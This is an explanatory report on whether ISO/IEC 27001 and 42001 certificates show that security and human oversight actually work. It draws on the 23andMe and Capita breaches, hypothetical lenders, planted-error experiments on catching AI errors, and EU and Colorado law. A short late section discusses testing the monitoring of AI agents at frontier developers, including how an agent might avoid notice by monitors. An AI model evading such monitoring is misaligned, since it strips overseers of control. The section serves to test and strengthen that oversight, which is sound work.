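23andMe sells genetic tests to the public. When it announced its certificate, 23andMe (2019) said its management system supported all the processes of its consumer testing business, so the certificate probably covered customers' online accounts. 23andMe (2020) reported that it had recently been recertified.

The company also mentioned the standard when it reported the breach. The ICO's *Report a personal data breach* form has a question about the preventive measures an organisation had in place, and 23andMe began its answer with a "rigorous" privacy and security programme in accordance with ISO 27001 and two related standards. This doesn't prove that its certificate was valid on the day the attack began, but a lapse seems unlikely.

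The attacker used a simple method known as credential stuffing, taking usernames and passwords stolen from other websites and trying them on 23andMe, where some customers had used the same ones. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), conducted with the ICO, reports that this opened 18,222 accounts. Many customers had switched on a feature that showed them the profiles of up to 5,000 genetic relatives, so the attacker could copy information about almost 7 million people.

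23andMe required its employees to use multi-factor authentication but made it optional for customers, about 78% of whom relied on a password alone. The company checked new passwords against a list of only 20,000 leaked ones, although it already subscribed to a service that could check them against hundreds of millions. Its penetration tests never simulated credential stuffing.

The regulators traced many of these gaps to the company's risk assessment. 23andMe's security chief told them that the company had not considered credential stuffing a high risk. An auditor who accepted that view would have had little reason to object to optional multi-factor authentication. Similarly, an auditor who accepts Lender B's lenient risk rating has little reason to object to its sign-off.

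An auditor had good grounds to challenge this assessment. Credential stuffing was a well-known attack, and the accounts contained health and ancestry data. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against 23andMe also lists credential stuffing attacks in 2019 and 2020 among the relevant earlier events. An auditor can more easily fault a risk rating that ignores the company's own history than one that is merely optimistic. An auditor at Lender B could likewise look for complaints and successful appeals that don't fit the lender's view of the risk.

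23andMe's staff also missed several warnings. In July 2023 the attacker logged in to a single account more than a million times in one day, which crashed the platform. Later that month someone tried to transfer customer profiles out of about 400 accounts. In August a person claimed to have stolen data on 10 million customers, and the security team closed the case after four days as a hoax. Staff looked into each event but didn't connect them.

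The regulators later identified two periods of intense attack by comparing the number of successful and failed logins each day. 23andMe had the data for this but wasn't monitoring the ratio. Lender A could similarly track how often its officers reverse a recommendation. If the rate fell to almost zero every December, the lender would have a reason to look at that month's files, even if each contained a completed review.

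### What the regulators made of the certificates

The certificate didn't protect either company from a finding that its security was inadequate.

| | Capita | 23andMe |
|---|---|---|
| Certified at the time? | Yes, according to the ICO | Very probably |
| Affected systems in scope? | Unclear | Probably |
| Main failures | Limits on administrator accounts; response to alerts | Customer logins; risk assessment; detection |
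| How the ICO treated certification | Used ISO 27001 as one of its yardsticks | Found no relevant approved certification |
| ICO fine | £14 million | £2.31 million |

Certification may have counted against Capita. The ICO included ISO 27001 among the standards it considered and noted Capita's certification status. It found that Capita had not followed the part of the standard on managing technical weaknesses, which recommends acting promptly and dealing with high-risk systems first. The ICO did not comment on whether Capita followed the rest of the standard.

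This doesn't necessarily mean an auditor should have withdrawn the certificate. The ICO quoted these points mainly as things an organisation "should" do, so they are probably recommendations. The ICO was also applying data protection law, which requires security appropriate to the risk. A company can't satisfy that law by setting itself a lenient risk threshold.

Under the same law, the ICO considers whether a company follows an approved certification scheme when it decides on a fine. The ICO found no relevant schemes in 23andMe's case, so the company's ISO certificates didn't reduce its fine. The joint investigation lists the safeguards 23andMe said it had on its customer platform, such as a firewall, monitoring software and a security team on call around the clock. The list doesn't include the certificate, which makes sense because a certificate can't itself block a login.

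Spain's regulator fined the company €2.4 million over the same breach and found much the same weaknesses in customer logins, according to *The 23andMe cyber saga continues at a global scale*, by the law firm Slaughter and May.

Unlike a certification auditor, the regulators knew which attack had succeeded and could spend months on a single failure. In the 23andMe case, they interviewed staff and read messages in which the chief product officer had argued for stronger logins before the breach was discovered. An auditor with a few days to cover the whole standard could not have done all this, but could have asked the security staff which improvements they had proposed and failed to get.

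In April 2026, after the breach, 23andMe was still describing its certificates to customers in *Our Approach to Security* by saying that outside auditors had "rigorously reviewed and approved our security practices". A customer could easily take this to mean that the auditors had tested whether an attacker could get into her account.

### The case for certification

Certification may still reduce breaches on average. The best-known figure in its favour comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certification scheme. The scheme covers a short list of technical controls, including firewalls, access control and prompt software updates. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

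If 100 of every 10,000 organisations without the controls made a claim each year, only 8 of every 10,000 with them would. Such a large gap is hard to dismiss, but the controls may not explain all of it. Organisations that seek certification may be more careful in other ways. Smaller British organisations can also get insurance automatically with their certificate, so the two groups of policyholders may differ in size and in how attractive they are to attackers.

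The ICO evidently thinks Cyber Essentials is useful. Its *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) directs organisations to the scheme for further support.

Survey data on Israeli companies provide better evidence of cause and effect. They indicate that adopting more security controls reduces the chance of a breach. Companies often improve their security after an attack, which can make good security look useless in a simple comparison. The analysis allowed for this and for some companies being more tempting targets.

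These findings support particular controls more than ISO/IEC 27001 itself. As *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) points out, ISO/IEC 27001 has more extensive controls than Cyber Essentials. But Cyber Essentials requires the same basic controls of every organization it certifies, and neither ISO standard does, so its good results don't easily carry over to ISO/IEC 42001. They would be more relevant to a scheme that required every certified lender to give its officers a working override.

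The 23andMe breach shows how much one control can matter. About 21.7% of its 14.9 million customers, or roughly 3.2 million people, used multi-factor authentication or logged in through Google or Apple. 23andMe reported that none of these customers were affected, whereas about 5,000 would have been if the attacker had broken into their accounts at the same rate as the others.

That figure needs some caution because 23andMe's first search for compromised accounts left out those with multi-factor authentication or a Google login, which the company assumed were safe. Customers who chose the extra protection may also have been less likely to reuse passwords. But a difference of thousands of accounts is hard to explain entirely by these two factors, and both groups had accounts with the same company, under the same management system.

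## How to test whether human oversight works in operation

Someone has to test a lender's refusal reviews deliberately, because no outside attack will show how well they work, as attacks did for security at Capita and 23andMe. The most direct test is to insert wrong recommendations into the officers' ordinary work and count how many they reverse.

Researchers have run tests like this in several fields, with mostly poor results. In two experiments from 2026, people missed about half or more of the planted errors. An auditor checking conformity would not have noticed these misses, because the participants did the work and left records of it. ISO/IEC 42001 allows such tests but doesn't require them.

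### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. The paper focuses on the EU's AI Act, but any auditor faces the same choice of methods.

A checklist turns each requirement into an item to tick. Langer and colleagues give examples such as whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, whether she is adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could check these at Lender A in a morning. But as Langer and colleagues point out, a checklist can lead people to assume that oversight works when no one has shown that it does. It is also unclear where the list should end, since it could also cover the overseer's skills or the longest shift she may work. And without concrete standards, a company can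 defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while someone records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. A company could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a credit score. These tests give actual evidence of effectiveness, but they require people who can design and interpret them, whom small businesses rarely employ. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

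Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A lender with trained officers and a working override would pass easily, even if the officers missed many errors. It would be safer to test wherever a missed error would do serious harm, even when the checklist result is clear.

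Something similar can happen when assessors examine the AI system itself. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a program that sorts facial expressions into four emotions. Its documentation correctly gave an accuracy of about 54%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Technical testing then showed a problem that the accuracy figure had not revealed. The program's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, so it was barely favouring one emotion over the others.

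### Hits and false alarms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes once she has enough evidence. For example, a credit officer might see that an applicant has a steady income, which the score apparently doesn't reflect. The cue has to be on her screen, and she has to notice and understand it. How much evidence she wants before acting depends partly on how serious she thinks the consequences of a mistake would be for her.

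Two rates describe her performance:

hit rate = wrong outputs she rejects ÷ all wrong outputs

false-alarm rate = sound outputs she rejects ÷ all sound outputs

The hit rate is meaningless on its own, because an officer who reversed every refusal would have a hit rate of 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that oversee other AI models, explains the terms with an overseer that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations and 58% of correct ones. It also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects an error and correctly identifies what was wrong. This measure is useful for human officers too, since a suspicious officer will catch some errors by luck.

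Suppose a tester gives Lender A's officers 1,000 recommended refusals. She has planted 50 wrongful ones and knows that the other 950 are justified. The officers sign off every case in the log, with these results:

| Illustrative numbers | Officer reversed it | Officer upheld it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted wrongful refusals | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Justified refusals | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

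An auditor checking the records would find 1,000 refusals, 1,000 completed reviews and 25 reversals. The reversals show that the override works and that officers use it. She would have good grounds to conclude that the lender follows its procedure.

The tester would conclude that the officers miss most wrongful refusals. The hit rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%, and the false-alarm rate is 10 ÷ 950, or about 1%. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 19% to 44%. That is precise enough to show that the officers fall short of an 80% target, but not that they fall short of a 40% target. If she planted 200 errors and the officers caught 60, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

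Both conclusions are correct, because they answer different questions.

The two rates also show whether review reduces the total number of mistakes. If 5% of the system's real recommendations were wrong, 1,000 recommended refusals would include 50 mistakes. After review there would be 45, made up of 35 the officers missed and 10 they introduced. If only 1% were wrong, review would increase the number of mistakes from 10 to about 17. At these rates, review reduces the total only if the system is wrong more than about 3.4% of the time. A lender might still want review at a lower error rate if it considers a wrongful refusal worse than a loan to someone who can't repay it.

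### Poor eyesight or a high bar

Officers may miss errors because they can't tell wrongful refusals from justified ones, or because they can but hesitate to overrule the system. Signal detection theory separates these. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of case. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence she wants before she rejects one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

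c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 30% becomes about −0.52. Lender A's officers have a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0 for guessing. Their criterion is about 1.4, far above the neutral value of 0. This means they can tell bad outputs from good ones fairly well but rarely act on what they notice.

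If the usual assumptions of the theory hold, the same officers could catch many more errors by lowering the bar:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate at the same d′ | Errors caught out of 50 | Justified refusals reversed out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as tested) | 30% | 15 | 10 |
| 5% | 55% | 28 | 48 |
| 10% | 69% | 35 | 95 |
| 19% (neutral criterion) | 81% | 41 | 177 |

So the lender should first find out why its officers are reluctant to reverse refusals. Perhaps reversing a refusal takes 20 minutes of paperwork, while upholding one takes a single click. If d′ had been close to 0, making them more willing to reverse refusals would only have produced more random reversals, and the officers would have needed better information or training.

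Adding reviewers can make errors less likely to be caught. If three officers vote on each case and each independently has a 30% chance of spotting an error, a majority spots it only about 22% of the time. If any one of the three can reverse the refusal, they catch about 66% of errors, but the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 3%. Real officers won't be fully independent, so the gain would probably be smaller.

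### Planting errors properly

The tester needs cases with known answers, which are hard to get in lending because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. She could take old applications for loans that were repaid, disguise them, attach a recommendation to refuse and put them in the queue. But these applicants were originally approved, so they may be easier to recognise as creditworthy than the people the system usually gets wrong.

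She also has to check that the sound cases really are sound. If she mixes planted errors with live refusals and assumes the live ones are all justified, she will count some real mistakes that officers correctly spotted as false alarms. If she alters the recommendation on a live application, she has to make sure no applicant gets a refusal letter because of the test.

The number of errors a tester plants can change the result. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. In the 10% condition, a majority vote of seven students did worse than a single student because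 most of them made the same mistake.

If 1% of Lender A's recommendations are wrong, a test with 5% planted errors will probably overstate how well its officers catch errors in ordinary work, and a test with 30% will overstate it more. Planting errors at the 1% rate would be more realistic but slow, since the lender would need 5,000 cases to include 50 errors. The lender could spread these cases over several months, which would also make it harder for officers to be unusually careful throughout the test.

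### How often people catch AI errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In the first round, they resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%).

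Participants' confidence was a poor warning of failure. In 79% of the cases where they failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The amount of typing and cursor movement also didn't distinguish successes from failures. In successful cases, participants spent a larger share of the time without typing, possibly because they were reading. Successful cases also took nearly twice as long as failed ones, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

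For an auditor with access to Lender A's software logs, a log full of clicks is weak evidence of careful review. The time an officer spends on each file is probably better evidence, although it can include time spent fixing defects the officer has found.

Experts don't necessarily do much better. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos, then showed them an AI system's ratings and reasons, after replacing some of the ratings with wrong ones. Participants knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors that were off by four points on the five-point scale, but only 29% of those off by two.

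The participants rated each video before they saw the AI's rating, and they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, even when they disagreed with the AI's. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that detecting an error doesn't always lead to a revision. But since the participants already had their own ratings, keeping a good one was often the right response. A credit officer who sees the score first has no earlier, independent judgement to keep.

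The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
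| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got fewer than half of these cases right. Scores were this low even though 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which should have made errors easier to notice than in a hospital where they are rare.

The experiment closest to the lender's situation involved about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Although they were clearly not rubber-stamping the advice, their rejections did nothing to filter out the bias. A 45% reversal rate in a lender's log would probably impress an auditor, but it would not show that reviewers were catching biased recommendations.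 EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

A University of Washington experiment supports the same conclusion. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI advice, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in that advice even when it was moderate.

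People can also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were deceptive with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. Their final judgements were right 76% of the time, so they would have done better to copy the model. People are bad at detecting lies, so this task is unfavourable for oversight, but the result shows why a test has to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject.

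Some evidence is more encouraging. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article, cites British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice and people who intervened when their self-driving cars got into danger. The child welfare experts presumably knew things about the families that the algorithm did not, whereas most of the experiments above gave people plausible errors and no outside information. A lender whose officers can phone the applicant might do better than these figures suggest, but it would have to test them to find out.

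### What training and interface design change

Training does not make people immune to automation bias. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

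The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases had no planted error. If the doctors in the first group scored 84.9% on the three cases without errors, they must have scored about 62% on the three with them. Every doctor had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, but it does show that a training certificate in an officer's file is poor evidence that she will catch errors.

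Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. After the first round of the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had really performed. In the second round, participants resolved 51.4% of the silent defects, up from 27.8%. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The effect of seeing the agent fail may also be short-lived. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These are small numbers, but if the pattern is real, a lender can't rely on a recent scandal to keep its officers alert.

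Epping and colleagues tested a way to give continuous feedback. On a platform where people label medical images, they mixed in practice images with known answers. When they raised the share of cancerous cells in the practice images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work, where the share stayed at 20%. Lender A could copy this by giving officers a few practice files each week, half of them wrongful refusals, and telling them straight away how they did. This would improve the oversight, and Lender A could measure it with a separate set of secret test files.

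Redesigning the screen has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. One new interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A lender that judged the new screen by whether its officers liked it would have wrongly concluded that it made their checks more accurate.

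Checking makes sense only up to a point. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a long-standing trade-off in automation between trusting the machine too much and doing everything oneself. A loan officer who reassesses every application from scratch will catch more errors, but the lender then saves nothing by using the scoring system.

### Assurance that comes closer to operation

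Some other kinds of assurance look at practice more closely than a management-system certificate does, without necessarily measuring whether people catch errors.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is one way to test whether oversight works in operation. An accountancy firm examines a company's controls over a period, often between three months and a year, whereas a Type 1 report covers their design on a single date. The Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. A customer with the report could learn, for example, that reviews were missing in 2 of 40 sampled cases, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show.

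But SOC 2 mainly covers areas such as security and confidentiality, and the auditor tests the controls that the company has described. If Lender A's control were "an officer reviews every recommended refusal", the 1,000 signed cases in the example would produce no exceptions. The same auditor would have to report a failure if the control were instead "officers reverse at least 80% of planted errors each quarter". The reliability of even a detailed report also depends on the auditor who wrote it, as the Delve allegations illustrate.

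Product certification, by contrast, evaluates the product itself against specified requirements, and the evaluation can include laboratory tests. ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for the certifying bodies. A certifier could check that the credit-scoring system has an override and that a reversed refusal stays reversed. But this would not check how people use the system, so Lender B could buy the certified system and switch the override off, as it did before. Because ISO/IEC 17065 also covers the certification of processes and services, someone could in principle write a scheme for the refusal review itself, with a minimum hit rate and a method for measuring it. The Standards Council of Canada wants to see sector schemes of this kind alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

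*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) describes a method intended to get more information from ISO/IEC 42001 audits of AI systems that control physical machines. The method breaks the standard into 159 questions and keeps the auditor's verdict on each. The assessor then scores the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including whether the organisation monitors and improves it, and records which part of the system the practice concerns, such as the sensors or the people who supervise the robot.

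The researchers tried the 159-question assessment on a fictional robotics company. It conformed on 143 questions (89.9%), but only 49 of those 143 answers (34.3%) reached the "high assurance" category. Other reasonable definitions of that category gave between 22.4% and 46.2%. The company was good at safety engineering, with an independent emergency stop, but had never defined its procedures for human oversight or remote operation. Because the company is fictional, the percentages are no guide to real certificate holders, but the example shows how a company can have a high conformity score and still have a major gap in human oversight.

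The researchers also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff couldn't intervene before the manoeuvre finished. The researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions from public records, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. Such a high share is about what one would expect, since investigators write about what went wrong.

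More usefully, Surve and colleagues ask whether Cruise's remote staff had enough time and authority to prevent further movement, and whether the car had an interlock that would have held it still. Even attentive, well-trained staff might not have changed the outcome. Timing staff responses in a simulated collision would have shown whether a person could respond before the car moved. CEDAR-42001 scores audit evidence and identifies where such a test is needed, but it doesn't include the test. Nobody has yet shown that two assessors would give the same scores.

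If these methods were applied to the 1,000 refusals at Lender A, they would give quite different answers:

| Form of assurance | What the assessor would examine | Would she discover the 30% hit rate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | The procedure, a sample of reviews, the lender's objectives | Only if the lender measures it |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the described controls operated over the period | Only if a control mentions it |
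| Product certification | The scoring system and its override | No |
| CEDAR-42001 | How well the lender monitors and improves its reviews | No, but she might notice that nobody measures it |
| Planted-error test | What officers do with known errors | Yes |

### Testing oversight at an AI developer

A company that develops frontier models has to oversee its own AI agents, which may take thousands of actions an hour on its systems, too many for people to read. Monitoring software flags suspicious actions and staff decide how to respond, much as Capita's security team did with its alerts.

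A tester could have an agent carry out harmless imitations of misconduct, such as copying a dummy password, and check whether the software flags each one and whether staff respond in time. Suppose the software flags 80% of these acts and staff respond in time to half of the alerts. The developer then stops 40% of the acts, although a report on the software alone would put the figure at 80%.

Testing whether human oversight works in operation needs access that a certification auditor doesn't normally have, and skills that the rules for auditors don't require. The tester has to think of ways an agent might avoid notice, which is closer to penetration testing than to checking a procedure. She also needs the developer's permission, so the developer can still decide which systems she sees and what she may publish.

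### Could an ISO/IEC 42001 audit include such a test?

Nothing in the standard prevents such testing, and several passages support it. Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to monitor whether its controls are effective, and a lender could do this by planting errors. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation that acts to make its staff competent, for example by training them, to evaluate whether the action worked. Testing officers before and after a course would be a natural way to do this.

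According to the guidance in B.6.2.6 of ISO/IEC 42001 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), assessing performance can require "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data". The guidance also recommends that assessments reflect real operation as closely as possible.

The more natural reading of B.6.2.6 is that it covers the performance of the AI system, not of the people who review its output. However, the standard's definition of performance includes the results an organisation achieves by using AI systems, and a refusal letter that an officer has approved is one of those results. This is enough to justify the test for a lender that wants to run it, but it doesn't oblige other lenders to do so, because the passage only describes what an assessment "can" require.

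Time is the main obstacle to having the certification auditor run the whole test. If an expert needed two hours to prepare and check each planted file, 50 files would take 100 hours, about twice the length of Lender A's initial audit. It makes more sense for the lender to run the test regularly and for the auditor to examine it. She could ask where the files came from and who knew about them, then recalculate the hit rate from the software's log.

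The auditor could also test an officer with ten files of her own, three of which contain errors. Suppose the officer catches at least two of the three. An officer with a true hit rate of 80% would do this about 90% of the time, and one with a hit rate of 30% about 22% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 4.1, so an auditor who had thought the two rates equally likely would become about 81% confident that the officer's rate is the higher one. That is a lot of information from perhaps two hours' work. The officer's hit rate in normal work is probably lower than in the test, though, because she will be unusually careful with an auditor beside her and errors are probably rarer than three in ten files.

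A poor result would count against the lender only if it breached a requirement, such as the lender's own target for catching errors. Lender B promised only a signature, so it could catch no errors and still get its certificate.

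## What weight laws and buyers give to the certificate

Lender B can get the same certificate as Lender A, so it matters how much credit regulators, courts and customers give it. EU law gives it very little. Following ISO/IEC 42001 creates no presumption that an organisation complies with the AI Act, even though the text became a European standard in 2026. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that promised legal credit, but repealed it before the credit took effect. Buyers can give the certificate as much weight as they like.

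### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system has to achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Nobody has to follow a standard, but a harmonised standard gives those who do a legal advantage. A standard reaches that position in four steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, which for the AI Act are CEN and CENELEC. A training course for committee officers, CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), calls this request a precondition for the last step.
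2. A committee drafts the standard. An annex, usually called Annex ZA, matches its clauses to the articles of the law.
3. The Commission assesses the result.
4. If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, according to the European Commission's amended request.

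If the supplier of the credit-scoring system built its override to a cited standard on human oversight, an authority that doubted the system would have to presume that it met the matching parts of Article 14 unless it had evidence otherwise. Without a cited standard, the supplier has to show compliance itself. The Commission put this more strongly in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, describing manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

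A supplier gets the presumption by following the standard, with or without a certificate. Under the Act, the supplier of a credit-scoring system also assesses the system's conformity itself.

The people who draft a cited standard have real influence over what the law demands. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman asks for more openness about how the standards organisations draft them.

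### Where EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 stands

CEN approved the 2023 text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), as a European standard on 13 March 2026. The standards bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it as a national standard by September and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The "EN" in EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 means that CEN has adopted the standard, not that the Commission has cited it. The European edition has no Annex ZA, and its foreword mentions no request from the Commission. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, the Official Journal had cited only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, by 21 October 2026. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 therefore gives no presumption of conformity.

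The missing annex can keep a standard from being cited in the Official Journal. CEN prepared EN ISO 20387:2020, a standard for biobanks, which store biological samples, at the Commission's request. According to a later EU decision, the Official Journal never cited it because it had no Annex Z. CEN had to revise the standard to add one. The Commission could follow the same process with ISO/IEC 42001, but it has chosen a different standard instead.

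### EN 18286 and the standard still to come on oversight

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with 13 elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, testing procedures and a way to report serious incidents. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the Substack writer adamleonsmith, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the Act's final text. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate quality management standard, which circulated in draft as prEN 18286.

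They adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained its legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives both dates). A buyer may now come across three European documents with similar-looking numbers:

| | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | EN 18286:2026 | prEN 18229-3 |
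|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI management system | Quality management system for the AI Act | Human oversight |
| Mainly for | Anyone who provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems | Providers of AI systems |
| Status | Published | Published | Draft |
| Cited in the Official Journal | No | Yes | No |

The October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines effectiveness in the same way as ISO/IEC 42001 but explains quality as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. The main difference is that the law sets the criteria, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the organisation, so a supplier following EN 18286 shouldn't be able to simply accept a risk as Lender B did.

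The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has a related reason for wanting purpose-built standards. It explained in a 2024 brief that the presumption of conformity applies to AI systems developed in accordance with those standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, so a supplier could meet all of them and still sell a system without a usable override. Autischer and colleagues reached a similar view of voluntary schemes after assessing an emotion-recognition system against a German catalogue. Their improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but they concluded that meeting them could not substitute for harmonised standards.

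An organisation can reuse the work it has done for ISO/IEC 42001. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a provider can build both standards into one system. The provider would have to add, for example, procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

The legal value of EN 18286 for Article 17 is less clear than the publicity suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, "especially Article 17". But the Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, a range that excludes Article 17. A provider who wants to rely on the presumption would have to check Annex ZA and the Commission's decision article by article.

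EN 18286 doesn't define good oversight either. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard addresses human oversight among other measures. But the draft has no clause devoted to oversight, and the detailed requirements are due in prEN 18229-3. Since both standards are for providers, the supplier can keep its presumption of conformity even if Lender B switches off the override.

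The certified AI developers are in a similar position with their general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not even requested standards for these models by October. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### When the high-risk duties start

Most of this has no legal consequence yet for either lender. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

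The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The earlier date applies to credit scoring of individuals. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that some systems on the market before then can use a grace period.

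So Lender B's arrangement won't breach the deployer's duty in Article 26 for at least another year. A customer who wants outside evidence about the lender's reviews before then may find only the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate available. That is an understandable reason to ask for the certificate, but it doesn't make it more informative.

### The defence that Colorado offered and withdrew

Colorado went much further than the EU in recognising the standard. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending. If the state's attorney general sued, a company could raise an affirmative defence, meaning that the company had to prove it. The defence had two parts:

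- The company had found and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
- It otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Dhiman notes that the Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 alongside NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

Suppose the scoring system wrongly refused more women than men. Lender A might discover this through its regular checks on wrongful refusals, and if it then corrected the problem, it could use the defence. Lender B would probably fail the first part of the defence even with a certificate, because it has no process for finding wrongful refusals and its officers couldn't reverse them. The defence also required compliance with a framework. A certificate wasn't required, but it would have been useful evidence of compliance.

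No company ever got to use it. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, after two years of attempts to amend the Act, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

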